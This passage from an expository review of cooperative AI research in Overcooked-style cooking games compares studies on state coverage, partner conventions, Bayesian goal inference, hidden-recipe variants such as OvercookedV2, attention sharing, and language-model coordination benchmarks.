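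The results for different training methods are less favourable to this view, because wider state coverage made agents more robust without making them better partners on average. Knott and colleagues trained some agents in games that started from states recorded in human play with other humans. These agents passed more tests in nearly every category, but their average score with 20 unfamiliar human models stayed the same if they had trained with an imitation of human play, and fell if they had trained with a rule-based human model.

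This may be because Gessler and colleagues saved states from pairings of the agents they were about to test, while Knott and colleagues used states that pairs of humans had reached. As Knott and colleagues point out, a human and an AI may reach quite different states from those two humans reach, in which case the agent becomes robust to the wrong ones.

The tests also leave out situations that matter for the dispute, because Knott and colleagues discarded cases with no single correct answer. For example, if a pot needs an onion, a finished soup needs a dish and the partner's hands are empty, the agent could reasonably fetch either item, depending on how the partner likes to play. An agent could therefore pass every test and still be poor at reading its partner's habits.

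### The objection from 2019

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that their human model might have helped only by leading the agent into more states, but they called this unlikely for two reasons. Their population agents should have been more robust than self-play agents but had the same trouble with the proxy human. Their planners, which can plan from any state, also showed the same broad pattern.

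The evidence from the population agents is weak, because groups of three probably offered little variety. The planners provide stronger evidence, because no state is unfamiliar to the joint planner. The reward it loses with the proxy human therefore shows that wrong expectations about φ can reduce performance even with perfect state coverage. But we cannot infer from this how much of a trained network's lost reward has the same cause.

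Carroll and colleagues conceded that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. To test this, they proposed training a single agent to play in arbitrary kitchens. They suggested that this variety might force self-play agents to learn the general ways of coordinating that humans use.

### Many kitchens, one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their program keeps only the walls of one of the five original kitchens, then places onions, plates, pots and serving points at random while ensuring that the players can still make soup. It can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The agents trained for three billion steps, each with only a copy of itself as a partner, and never saw the original five kitchens.

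In those five kitchens, they still had a higher average cross-play score than agents that had trained there, including fictitious co-play agents. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play agents scored zero, as did agents trained with E3T, a self-play method that makes the practice partner act partly at random. Jha and colleagues think that agents trained in one kitchen, even with varied partners, learn sequences such as moving to a particular square and interacting, rather than the general task of cooking and delivering onions.

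The researchers also had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. People scored significantly higher with the agent trained across kitchens than with fictitious co-play (p < .001). They scored higher still with E3T, which had trained in the kitchen being tested, but they rated the agent trained across kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating, and collided with it less often. An agent trained only with copies of itself could thus work reasonably well with people, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested.

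*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) uses the agent's own scores to choose its training kitchens and reports better results with a human proxy in five kitchens the agent had not seen.

### What varied partners add

If unfamiliar states were the only problem, training with varied partners should add little once an agent has trained in enough kitchens. In the first attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, Jha and colleagues added E3T's noisy partner to their method, and the average cross-play score in the original kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They attribute the drop to the difficulty of learning from so much variation at once, and suggest larger networks and longer training.

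In 2026, Zhang and colleagues made the combination work by training an agent with a pool of partners across many kitchens. It beat the method of Jha and colleagues in cross-play, both in the original five kitchens and in 100 new ones, and also with human partners. They also found that the agents in the pool still had different conventions, even though these agents had trained across kitchens in self-play. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise.

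Training in many kitchens had not led the agents to one shared way of playing. The researchers measured how much the agents varied on a scale where zero means that all agents act alike in the same state. Over the five kitchens, the average was 0.30 for agents trained across kitchens and 0.31 for the self-play agents used for fictitious co-play, which were each trained in a single kitchen. The agents trained across kitchens were more alike than the self-play agents in Coordination Ring (0.25 against 0.38) but less alike in Asymmetric Advantages.

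Zhang and colleagues also compared their own agent's actions in identical states with partners from early, middle and late stages of training. In all five kitchens, its choices depended on the partner's stage more than chance would explain (p < .001). A rule that maps each visible state to a fixed set of action probabilities cannot produce this pattern, so the agent was using earlier events in the game. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) starts from a similar premise and uses Overcooked-AI because an agent's best policy there depends on hidden characteristics of its partner.

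Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary the practice partners differently, by penalising them for coming near randomly chosen states. These partners therefore learn roundabout ways to make soup. The main agent trains partly with them and partly with copies of itself, always in the ordinary game. The table gives average scores for ten training runs of each method, with self-play first and cross-play second.

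| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Training across kitchens | Partners who take detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 221 / 219 | 257 / 256 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 203 / 175 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 112 / 81 | 193 / 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 82 / 52 | 246 / 168 |

The method also did best with 40 human players in all five kitchens. Its success does not settle the dispute, because a partner who takes a detour both creates unfamiliar states and has unfamiliar habits.

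The column for ordinary self-play gives reason for caution about the evidence from Gessler and colleagues. They found a gap of 2 points in Cramped Room and 61 in Forced Coordination, while Kang and colleagues found 66 and 190. Both teams trained ten self-play agents with versions of the same learning algorithm, so the gap depends heavily on the details of training, not just on the kitchen. A small gap can also accompany a poor score. Agents trained across kitchens lost only 30 points with strangers in Counter Circuit, but scored just 82 with their own copies.

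These experiments show that poor state coverage causes many of the failures that researchers had attributed to poor coordination. It may not cause all of them, because varied partners still help agents that have trained in a vast range of kitchens.

### Every kitchen still wants onion soup

The disagreement is about how an unfamiliar φ lowers the score. Carroll and colleagues emphasise wrong predictions of what the partner will do, while Gessler and colleagues emphasise states in which the agent cannot play well with anyone. Neither explanation involves uncertainty about θ. State augmentation changes where an episode begins, but not which soup earns points. Jha and colleagues likewise define their 10¹⁷ kitchens as different starting states of games that share one reward function, so Θ still has a single member.

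## The view that reading a partner's next task is already goal inference

Players in the original game arguably infer goals all the time, although both views so far assume that they never have to. A cook who sees her partner turn towards the plates and concludes that he is about to fetch one has inferred a hidden intention from a movement. Bayes' rule connects the two, just as it connects a reach for a tomato with a wish for tomato soup. On this view, the goals in the original game are small and short-lived, but players still have to infer them.

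Researchers often use language that supports the objection. *ToM2Vec* (2026) probes agents in a cooking game for a partner's beliefs, desires and next actions, but its six answer options for what a cook is trying to do are all kitchen steps, such as picking up a plate or serving a dish, rather than recipes.

### Bayesian Delegation, step by step

The best case for the objection is an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built it for their own cooking game, in which two or three agents chop tomatoes and lettuce, put them on plates and deliver one finished dish within 100 time steps. The agents have never trained together and cannot communicate. Each can see the whole kitchen, but not what the others mean to do next. At every time step, each agent does the following:

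1. It lists the subtasks that can start now, such as chopping the tomato, and every way of allocating the cooks to them. Two cooks and two subtasks give four allocations. In two of them the cooks split the work, and in the other two they share a subtask.
2. It gives each allocation a starting probability, which is higher if the subtasks in it can be finished quickly. It resets these probabilities whenever a subtask is completed or a new one becomes available.
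3. It works out how likely each cook's latest move would be under each allocation. A planner estimates how much every possible move would help with a subtask, and the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β × that value). If β is 0, the agent expects random moves. If β is very large, it expects perfect ones.
4. It uses these probabilities to update its belief in each allocation by Bayes' rule.
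5. It picks the most probable allocation and plans its own next move. If it has a subtask to itself, it predicts the others' movements and plans around them. If it shares one, it plans for everyone on that subtask as if it controlled them all, then carries out its own part.

Suppose a cook stands midway between the lettuce and the tomato and can step towards either. A step the wrong way leaves her two steps farther from her target than a step the right way. With a penalty of 1 per step and β at 1.3, the value Wang and colleagues used, a cook who wants the lettuce is e^2.6, or about 13, times more likely to step towards it than away. One step towards the lettuce therefore raises an observer's belief that she will chop it from 50 to about 93 per cent.

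This method is called inverse planning because the agent uses a planner to predict moves from intentions, then infers the intentions from the moves it observes. The robot in Malik and colleagues' sandwich-and-soup game reasons similarly, but about recipes instead of ways to divide up the work.

### How much the inference helps

Wang and colleagues compared the algorithm with four simpler agents on three recipes in three kitchens. The table gives the average number of time steps to finish, so lower is better.

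| Agent | Two copies | Three copies | Paired with other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Same, but starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Same, but never updates its beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a subtask | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62.5 |
| Ignores what the others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 63.4 |

Bayesian Delegation did best in every column, but inference from behaviour accounts for only part of its lead. The agent that never updates on its partner's moves has the same sensible starting beliefs, and with two cooks it was only about two steps slower. With three cooks, it was about seven steps slower. When the partner was of another type, Bayesian Delegation led the agent with equal starting beliefs by just 0.6 steps, with a standard error of about 0.8 on each average.

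Inference mattered more when the cooks had to make a salad across a counter that neither could cross. They could combine the chopped tomato, chopped lettuce and plate in three orders, and both had to settle on the same one. Agents that didn't learn from each other's moves could agree only by luck, and they often got stuck, each holding an item the other needed.

In a separate experiment, 45 people watched six scenes of two cooks at work and rated how likely each cook was to be doing each task. Bayesian Delegation's beliefs matched the average ratings better than those of the other four agents. The researchers had fitted β to these ratings, but β is a single number, so the result is still good evidence that the algorithm infers intentions somewhat as people do. However, the participants could see the recipe on the same page as the scene, so they too were working out who was doing what towards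 a dish they already knew.

An agent also has to act on a correct reading of its partner's task. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, apply the same kind of inference to agents that plan with a large language model. They count how often an agent correctly estimates its partner's current task but carries on with a task that doesn't complement it, and call this the belief-action gap. Their agent keeps checking its partner's moves against its current estimate, and if they become too improbable, it drops what it is doing and replans. Agents with simpler rules for when to replan can earn a similar reward, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game.

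### Stations, moves and speeds

Two experiments from 2024 show how loosely researchers use the words "goal" and "intention". In *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung, Roncone and colleagues, 2024), 20 people played a version of Overcooked alone. In each round they delivered three soups in any order: one with two tomatoes and an onion, one with two onions and a cabbage, and one with three fish. A Bayesian model used the first part of each walk to predict its "goal", giving higher probability to destinations for which the path so far was little or no detour.

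The predictor guessed only which ingredient or dish station the player was walking to, not which soup she wanted. Even a perfect guess might not identify the soup, because two of the three soups contain onions. And since she had to deliver all three, knowing which came next would reveal the order of her work but not its purpose. The main finding was that when the researchers rearranged the stations and added obstacles so that paths to different stations diverged early, the predictor was at least as accurate as in the other kitchens at nearly every stage of a walk.

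The other experiment helps the human to read the AI instead of the reverse. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict an AI cook's next three actions from the last ten steps of the game, and showed the predictions on the human's screen as arrows and icons. They divided 87 participants into groups that saw these predictions, random ones or none. The trained predictor raised scores in four of the five kitchens, with both self-play and fictitious co-play partners, even though between 13 and 40 per cent of the predicted actions were wrong in games with people. In the fifth kitchen, the players had an obvious way to divide the work and their routes hardly crossed, so there was little to predict. All groups had the same goal, so the gain came entirely from knowing more about φ.

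*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* tests whether agents learn to model their partners without any built-in method for it. The researchers trained a network with memory in Overcooked-AI, rewarding it only for soup. Its partners differed in how quickly they could do two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving. Unusually, the agent could choose at any time step which job its partner worked on.

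To see what the agent had learned, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each partner's two speeds from the network's memory. At the start of a game, the classifiers did no better than ones trained on random data, but they improved as the game went on. They did best when the agent had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. They did worse with an agent that had trained with the same variety but couldn't assign jobs than with one that had trained with only one partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, soup production fell, then recovered as the agent reassigned the work.

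These results support part of the objection, since they show that ordinary training can produce a model of a partner. But the agent modeled its partner's skill, and it did not have to guess the partner's next job because it chose that job itself. In the same experiments, a faster agent was under less pressure to model its partner and settled on a way of playing that didn't depend on who the partner was. Agents seem to learn a hidden fact about a partner only when their own best action depends on it.

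### Three recipes at the same price

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses the version of the game that comes closest to removing the distinction between a subtask and a goal. The kitchen is divided, and there are three possible salads. Each needs one ingredient from each side, so neither cook can make any of them alone. The cooks have 40 time steps, cannot talk, and must settle on the same salad. A partner's choice of recipe is hidden until she acts on it, and a cook who misjudges it may deliver nothing.

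But any finished salad earns each cook 10 points. If the partner wanted lettuce and onion and the pair delivered tomato and carrot, the score would be the same as if she had wanted tomato and carrot. Her preferred recipe is therefore a convention, part of φ, by the test in the first section.

How the agents learn to play shows the difference. Biswas and colleagues first wrote scripted cooks that each make only one salad. They then trained a second group of agents with these cooks, which learned to wait until a partner's choice was clear and then follow it. Finally, they trained the NestRL agent with frozen members of the second group, and it learned to lead. With unfamiliar partners of the same kind, it committed to a recipe first in 80 per cent of games, and when it led, the partner's first ingredient belonged to its recipe 84 per cent of the time. The pair delivered a salad in 82 per cent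 of games, compared with 63 per cent for the same kind of network trained only with scripted cooks.

Leading works because the agent loses nothing by overriding its partner's choice. Suppose instead that only one of the three salads earned a reward, each was equally likely to be that one, and only the partner knew which. An agent that always chose first, with a partner who always followed, would deliver the right salad a third of the time.

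In a harder version with six recipes, each partner can make only two of them, and the agent doesn't know which two. The NestRL agent probes by picking up an ingredient and watching the partner. A partner who can use that ingredient responds after a median of 12 steps, against 29 for one who can't. The agent succeeds in 77 per cent of games, while agents trained by other methods succeed in 28 to 41 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, playing without any training for the task, does better than NestRL in the first version (89 per cent) but succeeds in only 33 per cent of games in the second. Its success rate rises from 16 per cent in the first game with a partner to 46 per cent in the fifth game with the same partner. The probing is real inference about a hidden fact, and a wrong inference can lose the whole game. But the hidden fact is which two salads the partner can make, and either one is acceptable.

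Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play the three-salad version. Participants delivered a salad in 79.6 per cent of games with the NestRL agent and 52.0 per cent with the strongest rival agent. Under the instructions, a game counted as a success only if the dish contained the ingredient that the participant had picked up. This rule makes the participant's choice matter somewhat, but every salad needs an ingredient from her side anyway, and the agent had trained with a reward for any salad. For future work, the researchers list hidden goals, where the human has private information about the task or the outcome she prefers.

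### Means and ends

The reply to this objection is that inferring a partner's next task and inferring the goal use the same method, but that this doesn't make them the same problem. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) uses a single update for an agent that knows neither its team's task nor how its teammates behave. Each hypothesis combines a possible task with a possible way the teammates behave. Yet the paper lists identifying the task and identifying the teammates as separate problems, and it describes zero-shot coordination as a case where the agent already knows the task and only has to identify its teammates.

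Ignoring this distinction makes results hard to interpret. In the Overcooked experiment of *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (2022), an agent takes fewer than ten time steps on average to identify which of six "tasks" it faces. These tasks differ in whether the agent is cook or helper and in the type of teammate, for example one who rushes ahead or one who only reacts. A reader who saw only the headline result might think the agent had worked out what its teammate wanted to cook.

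A subtask is a means to a goal that both players already share, so misreading a partner's subtask has the same effect as misjudging any other habit. The pair may deliver fewer dishes, or run out of time in NestRL's kitchen, but the agent cannot serve the wrong dish.

Bayesian Delegation depends even more directly on the shared goal. A program generates its list of subtasks by taking the finished dish as input and searching for the shortest ways to make it. Without the recipe, the agent has no allocations to compare, so someone has to supply θ before the inference can start.

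In a game, the reward function determines which outcome is the final goal. A defender of the objection could answer that calling soup the goal and the plate a subtask may look arbitrary, since soup is itself a means to a meal, and a meal is a means to a pleasant evening. This is a fair point about human psychology, but the goal of a game depends on what its designer rewards. If the designer rewarded only complete meals and hid the menu from the assistant, the choice of soup would become a step towards a hidden goal.

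### Whether the skill carries over

The objection does establish that reading subtasks could be a useful part of inferring goals. For an assistant that doesn't know the recipe, the update can be written as

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × Σ [ P(subtask | θ) × P(partner's moves | subtask) ]

where the sum runs over the subtasks she might be doing. Bayesian Delegation already calculates the last factor. The middle one, which says how likely a person with a given goal is to choose each subtask, is new, and an agent cannot learn how it varies with the goal in a kitchen with one recipe.

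Two recipes from *Too many cooks*, a plain chopped tomato and a salad of tomato and lettuce, show that identifying a partner's subtask can leave her goal uncertain. Suppose that she is equally likely to want either dish and, if making the salad, to start with either vegetable. If the assistant is certain that she has started on the tomato, its belief that she wants the plain tomato rises only from 50 to 67 per cent. If she starts on the lettuce, it can be sure that she wants the salad.

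No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to read subtasks in a game with a known goal and then tested whether this helps it infer an unknown one. The closest is *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), in which an agent carries estimates of its partner's abilities from one task to another. The Overcooked partners include one that can't handle vegetables and one that can't cut or deliver. These estimates describe what a partner can do, which is again φ. The 2025 study of recurrent agents proposes moving a network's memory of a partner between agents and tasks, but leaves the experiment to future work.

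The skill might not transfer by itself. The recurrent agents kept much less information about their partners when they could not use it to assign jobs, and an agent trained with one recipe has no use for knowing which recipe its partner wants. A direct test would compare two agents that score equally well in the onion kitchens, one good at predicting its partner's next subtask and one poor at it. Each would play with a partner who alone knows which of two soups will score.

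## Variants with changing orders, and with a recipe only one player can see

A cooking game can test whether an agent infers a goal only if the game has more than one dish and only the agent's partner knows which dish counts. Many later versions have several dishes, but most show the orders to both players. A few show the recipe to only one player, which puts the other in much the same position as an assistant.

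### Orders that both players can see

Later releases of Overcooked-AI have tomatoes as well as onions, and let the designer of a kitchen choose which soups earn points. The blog post *Overcooked* describes the rules of the December 2023 code, which its author worked out by experiment because there was no official description. A soup can have one, two or three ingredients, so there are nine possible recipes. A file for each kitchen lists the soups that earn points and any bonus soups, which usually earn double. In one kitchen, each onion adds 21 points and 15 time steps of cooking, and each tomato adds 13 points and 7 steps. A soup of two onions and a tomato is on that kitchen's bonus list, so it earns 110 points instead of 55.

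The players now have to weigh a soup's value against its cooking time, and they may have different ideas about which to make next. But both can use the same list, so no part of the goal is hidden. The agents in *ToM2Vec* play with such a list, and their instructions include the rule that only soups matching an active order earn points.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) adds two kitchens with tomato orders, Distant Tomato and Many Orders. In one example, a soup of three onions or three tomatoes earns points, but a mixture earns none. An agent therefore has to notice which ingredient its partner is using and add the same one. As with the three salads in NestRL, either soup earns points, so the partner's choice between them is part of φ.

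Other versions add time pressure. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, built one with three open orders at a time. Each order expires after 60 to 70 seconds, which loses the pair 5 points. The human can give the AI instructions by text or speech. If she asks it to cook the first soup on the order list, a large language model checks the list to work out which soup she means. Liu and colleagues call this inferring her intention, but every open order earns points, so she is only choosing which one to make next.

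CoGrid, a software toolkit, includes a kitchen where orders arrive at random and incur a penalty if they expire. Both agents see the same queue and neither can know what the next order will be, so watching the partner does not help to predict it.

An agent that can read the orders is in the same position as in the original game, no matter how varied or hurried the orders are. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) classes the original as a game of perfect information. During play, the paper's agent estimates only a single number about its partner, which measures how close to optimal the partner's moves are.

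### How OvercookedV2 hides the recipe

Gessler and colleagues, having concluded that the original game mainly tests state coverage, designed OvercookedV2 so that agents would have to coordinate to score well. They began by letting each agent see only the part of the kitchen within a set distance. This is not enough by itself. If every game starts in the same way and nothing in it is random, two agents can each memorise a fixed sequence of actions, and it makes no difference what they see. Even in a game with some randomness, an agent may be able to deduce the hidden part from the part it can see. The designers therefore added a random fact that one player can look up and the other can't:

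1. The kitchen has dispensers for several ingredients, and a recipe is any combination of three units. With onions and broccoli there are four recipes.
2. At the start of a game, the program picks a recipe, with equal probability for each. It can pick a new one after a delivery.
3. A block in the kitchen, the recipe indicator, displays the current recipe. An agent can read it only when the block is within its view.
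4. A dish that matches the recipe earns both players 20 points. As an option, a wrong dish costs them 20.

If there are two possible recipes and wrong dishes carry no penalty, an agent with access to everything it needs can ignore its partner and alternate between the two dishes. The penalty reduces that strategy's average reward to zero.

Two further options give the agents reliable information. One is a button that reveals the recipe for a limited time, but the agents lose points for pressing it. The other is a signal that shows when a delivery was correct. Gessler and colleagues call this information "grounded" because its meaning doesn't depend on the intentions of whoever produces it.

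Gessler and colleagues first tried the new rules in familiar kitchens. In their version of Asymmetric Advantages, only the agent on the right can see the indicator, so the other has to wait until its partner demonstrates the recipe by starting to cook. Agents trained together learned to do this. Gessler and colleagues thought these kitchens were still too easy, because demonstrating the recipe is a straightforward solution that should also work with strangers. That makes the kitchens useful for testing assistance, though, because a person who wants onion soup and starts adding onions to a pot gives the same kind of demonstration.

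### Three kinds of kitchen

They then designed three families of harder kitchens, each with a smaller and a larger layout. In all of them, only one cook can see the indicator.

| Family | How the other cook can find out the recipe |
|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | The informed cook can press the button, at a cost, or try to signal by moving around or putting items on counters |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | The informed cook can only signal, but both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct |
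| Demo Cook | The informed cook puts ingredients in the pot; there is no button and no feedback on deliveries |

In Test-Time Protocol Formation, two strangers have to invent a code while they play. For example, the informed cook might leave an onion on a counter, and its partner might guess that this means onion soup and serve one. If the delivery is correct, they can use the same signal next time. The recipe changes after a delivery, so knowing the last recipe is of little use. The uninformed cook can still apply what it has learned about how its partner signals, which is part of φ, to later dishes.

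Demo Cook is the variant closest to an assistance game. The uninformed cook never learns whether a dish scored, so it can't find the recipe by trial and error, and nobody can tell it the recipe. It has to work out what to serve from what its partner is cooking.

### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Gessler and colleagues tested four training methods, with ten agents per method and 500 games per pairing. Agents could see two cells in every direction, started in random positions and lost points for wrong dishes. Each of the two recipes used three units of one ingredient. The agents' networks had memory, which they needed to remember the recipe after walking away from the indicator.

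Three of the methods were ordinary self-play, state augmentation and fictitious co-play. The fourth, other-play, comes from Hu and colleagues' work on the lever game. Other-play randomly swaps the labels of the two ingredients during training, separately for each agent, so what looks like an onion to one may look like broccoli to the other. This is meant to stop a pair from relying on conventions that strangers would not share.

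These are the average scores in the smaller Demo Cook kitchen, Demo Cook Simple:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 | 36 |
| State augmentation | 170 | 112 |
| Other-play | 149 | 47 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22 | 1 |

Two ordinary self-play agents that trained together score the equivalent of eight or nine correct dishes. When agents from different training runs are paired, the average falls to fewer than two. Scores vary widely between pairings, with a standard deviation of 82 points.

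State augmentation more than tripled the score with strangers and removed well over half of the gap. Gessler and colleagues note that a significant gap remains, and conclude from all six kitchens that state coverage is not enough for good coordination. But in Demo Cook Simple, poor state coverage still accounts for much of the failure. A low score there does not show whether the agent misread the evidence about the recipe or its partner led it into a situation it had never practised.

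In the other kitchens, state augmentation helped much less. The table shows only cross-play scores. Ordinary self-play agents scored at least 145 in each of these kitchens with their own training partners.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
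| Test-Time Simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook Wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

An average score of −81 in Test-Time Simple means that strangers served about four more wrong dishes than correct ones. They would have scored zero by standing still. In the original game, a pair that coordinates badly may deliver nothing, but its score can't fall below zero. Here, agents can cook efficiently and still get a negative score because they commit to the wrong recipe.

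Fictitious co-play did best with strangers in the four kitchens without demonstrations and worst in both Demo Cook kitchens. Even its best score, 46, is little more than two correct dishes. Gessler and colleagues suggest that it may need a larger training pool. They used 24 practice partners (eight self-play agents, each saved at three stages), while Strouse and colleagues had used 96.

### A carried onion and an onion on the counter

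Recordings of the games show that self-play agents invent codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter to indicate the recipe. Partners from another training run haven't learned the same code, so the pair stalls or keeps delivering the wrong dish.

Bayes' rule explains why a code of this kind is useless to a stranger, while a carried ingredient is not. The uninformed cook doesn't know its partner's habits, so it has to average over the habits the partner might have:

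P(action | θ) = Σ P(φ) × P(action | θ, φ)

where the sum runs over the possible habits φ. Suppose that the recipe is equally likely to be onion or broccoli soup, and that half of all agents leave an onion on the counter to mean onion soup, while the other half do so to mean broccoli soup. The probability of seeing the onion there is then 50 per cent under either recipe, so the uninformed cook's belief stays at 50 per cent. It can't learn θ from the signal until it has learned φ.

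Carrying an onion to the pot, by contrast, is evidence about the recipe even without any prior agreement, because it is a necessary step in making onion soup. As an invented example, cooks who know the recipe might carry an onion to the pot first 90 per cent of the time when it is onion soup and 10 per cent of the time when it is broccoli soup. Someone who thought the two recipes equally likely and then saw a cook do this would be 90 per cent confident that the recipe was onion soup. A human partner would provide the same evidence without any training and without meaning to communicate.

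This difference probably explains why state augmentation helped much more in Demo Cook Simple than in the Test-Time kitchens. An agent that can handle unfamiliar situations can use an onion in a pot, but practicing in more situations won't teach it what an onion on a counter means to a new partner.

It also shows the limits of other-play. Swapping the labels rules out a code such as "I stand by the plates when the recipe is onion soup", because what the informed cook sees as onion may be labelled broccoli for its partner. But one pair of agents can still settle on "cook the ingredient I show you", and another pair on "cook the one I don't show you". Both rules work however the labels are swapped, but an agent using one fails completely with a partner using the other.

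*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) extended other-play so that agents no longer need a list of labels to swap. Each agent first trains several good pairs, then searches for ways of changing their observations and actions that leave their expected score the same. It uses these changes in training to learn to work with more kinds of partner. In Grounded Coordination Simple, this raised the average cross-play score from 6.7 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores nearly closed, mostly because self-play got worse. A cross-play score of 15.8 is still less than one correct dish per game.

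The self-play agents in the same experiment were either highly compatible with each other or incompatible, with little in between, as one would expect if each had adopted one of a few opposing codes. This split may also explain why Muglich and colleagues found an average of 6.7 for self-play agents in this kitchen, while Gessler and colleagues had found −55. With only five or ten agents, the average depends heavily on how many happen to share a code.

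### Sharing attention

In October 2026, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested another way for strangers to understand each other in Demo Cook Simple. People often coordinate by noticing what the other person is looking at. The researchers gave their agents an artificial equivalent, called Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), which works as follows:

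1. Each agent's network produces an attention map, which shows how much weight it gives to each part of the scene.
2. At every step, each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step as an extra input.
3. During training, an additional objective encourages each agent to attend to the objects that its partner will attend to soon. A detector picks out the objects that matter, so the agents can't satisfy this objective by both attending to an empty corner.
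4. Other-play runs at the same time, to discourage arbitrary codes.

The researchers first tried the method in a simple game where two players must choose the same card out of five. Agents trained with it in separate runs matched 82 per cent of the time, while agents trained with other-play alone did no better than chance. All parts of the method mattered. Agents that shared their attention but were not trained to direct it at objects also did no better than chance.

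In Demo Cook Simple, an agent receives its partner's attention map only for cells that it can see itself, because the full map might reveal the recipe directly. This restriction limits how much the method can help, since the two views overlapped in only about 262 of 400 time steps. When they did overlap, they shared an average of 11 of the 50 cells in each view. In one recorded game, the informed cook comes back to the pot with the required ingredient. The uninformed cook's attention turns to that ingredient, which shows that the soup in the pot is the right one to deliver.

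The new agents averaged 143.3 points in self-play and 132.2 in cross-play, so they scored only about 11 points lower with partners they hadn't trained with. The table compares cross-play scores in the two studies of this kitchen.

| Training method | Gessler and colleagues, 2025 | Benintendi and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 36 | 104 |
| Other-play | 47 | 117 |
| State augmentation | 112 | – |
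| Self-play with extra randomness | – | 125 |
| MATE | – | 132 |

The two columns are not directly comparable because the agents saw the kitchen differently. Benintendi and colleagues gave each agent a picture centred on itself, while the 2025 agents saw their surroundings placed on a map of the whole kitchen. With the older format, agents also developed conventions tied to particular places, which swapping the ingredients does not prevent. The researchers credit the new format for the improvement in other-play from 47 to 117, a much larger gain than the 15 points that shared attention added.

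MATE's lead over the other methods in 2026 is also uncertain. The average for other-play has a margin of about 11 points and the average for self-play with extra randomness has a margin of about 14, so self-play with extra randomness may be as good as MATE. MATE's average has a margin of only 3 points, which suggests that it works more consistently from one training run to the next.

The bigger difficulty for an assistant is that the attention map is read from inside the partner's network, and a human partner doesn't have one. Tracking the person's gaze might be a substitute, but Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners and leave open whether the signal would be useful with people.

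### When the informed cook can explain

A partner who knows the recipe and can talk does not need to demonstrate it. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the game for pairs of agents that run on large language models. One agent is the chef and the other is the assistant, and only the chef has the recipe. They work in separate areas joined by a counter. The assistant has the ingredients, the dishes, a chopping board and a blender, while the chef has a pot, an oven and the serving point, so neither can finish an order alone.

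There are 30 recipes at six levels of difficulty. To make baked pumpkin soup, for example, the pair has to slice a pumpkin, bake the slices, cook them in a pot, and serve the soup in a dish. The assistant's part takes seven actions, from picking up the pumpkin to leaving a dish on the counter, and the chef's takes nine. The time limit is one and a half times the length of the fastest possible solution.

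The agents exchange messages in ordinary language. When the chef wants something done, it must also write a formal request that names the exact action, such as picking up an apple from the ingredient dispenser. This allows Sun and colleagues to score each request and each response separately, by comparing what an agent did with a reference list of the right actions:

score = (1 + β²) × D / (m + β² × n)

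Here m is the number of actions on the reference list, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number of its actions that match the list in the right order. The weight β, set at 0.95, determines how strongly unnecessary actions reduce the score. In one example, an agent has to fetch, chop and hand over tofu in five actions. It does the first three correctly, then picks up an egg and puts it on the counter instead. Three of its five actions match the list, so it scores 0.6. A request or a response counts as correct if it raises this score.

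The researchers tested ten models, each of which played both roles, and repeated every task ten times. The table shows how often two of the best models completed the order.

| Level | Collaborative actions required | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 5 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 7 | 68% | 56% |
| 4 | 9 | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 12 | 2% | 4% |
| 6 | 17 | 4% | 6% |

Ten volunteers, working in pairs with the same information, performed almost perfectly at every level. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence of what current models can do. The types of mistake are more useful because they show which skill the test depends on.

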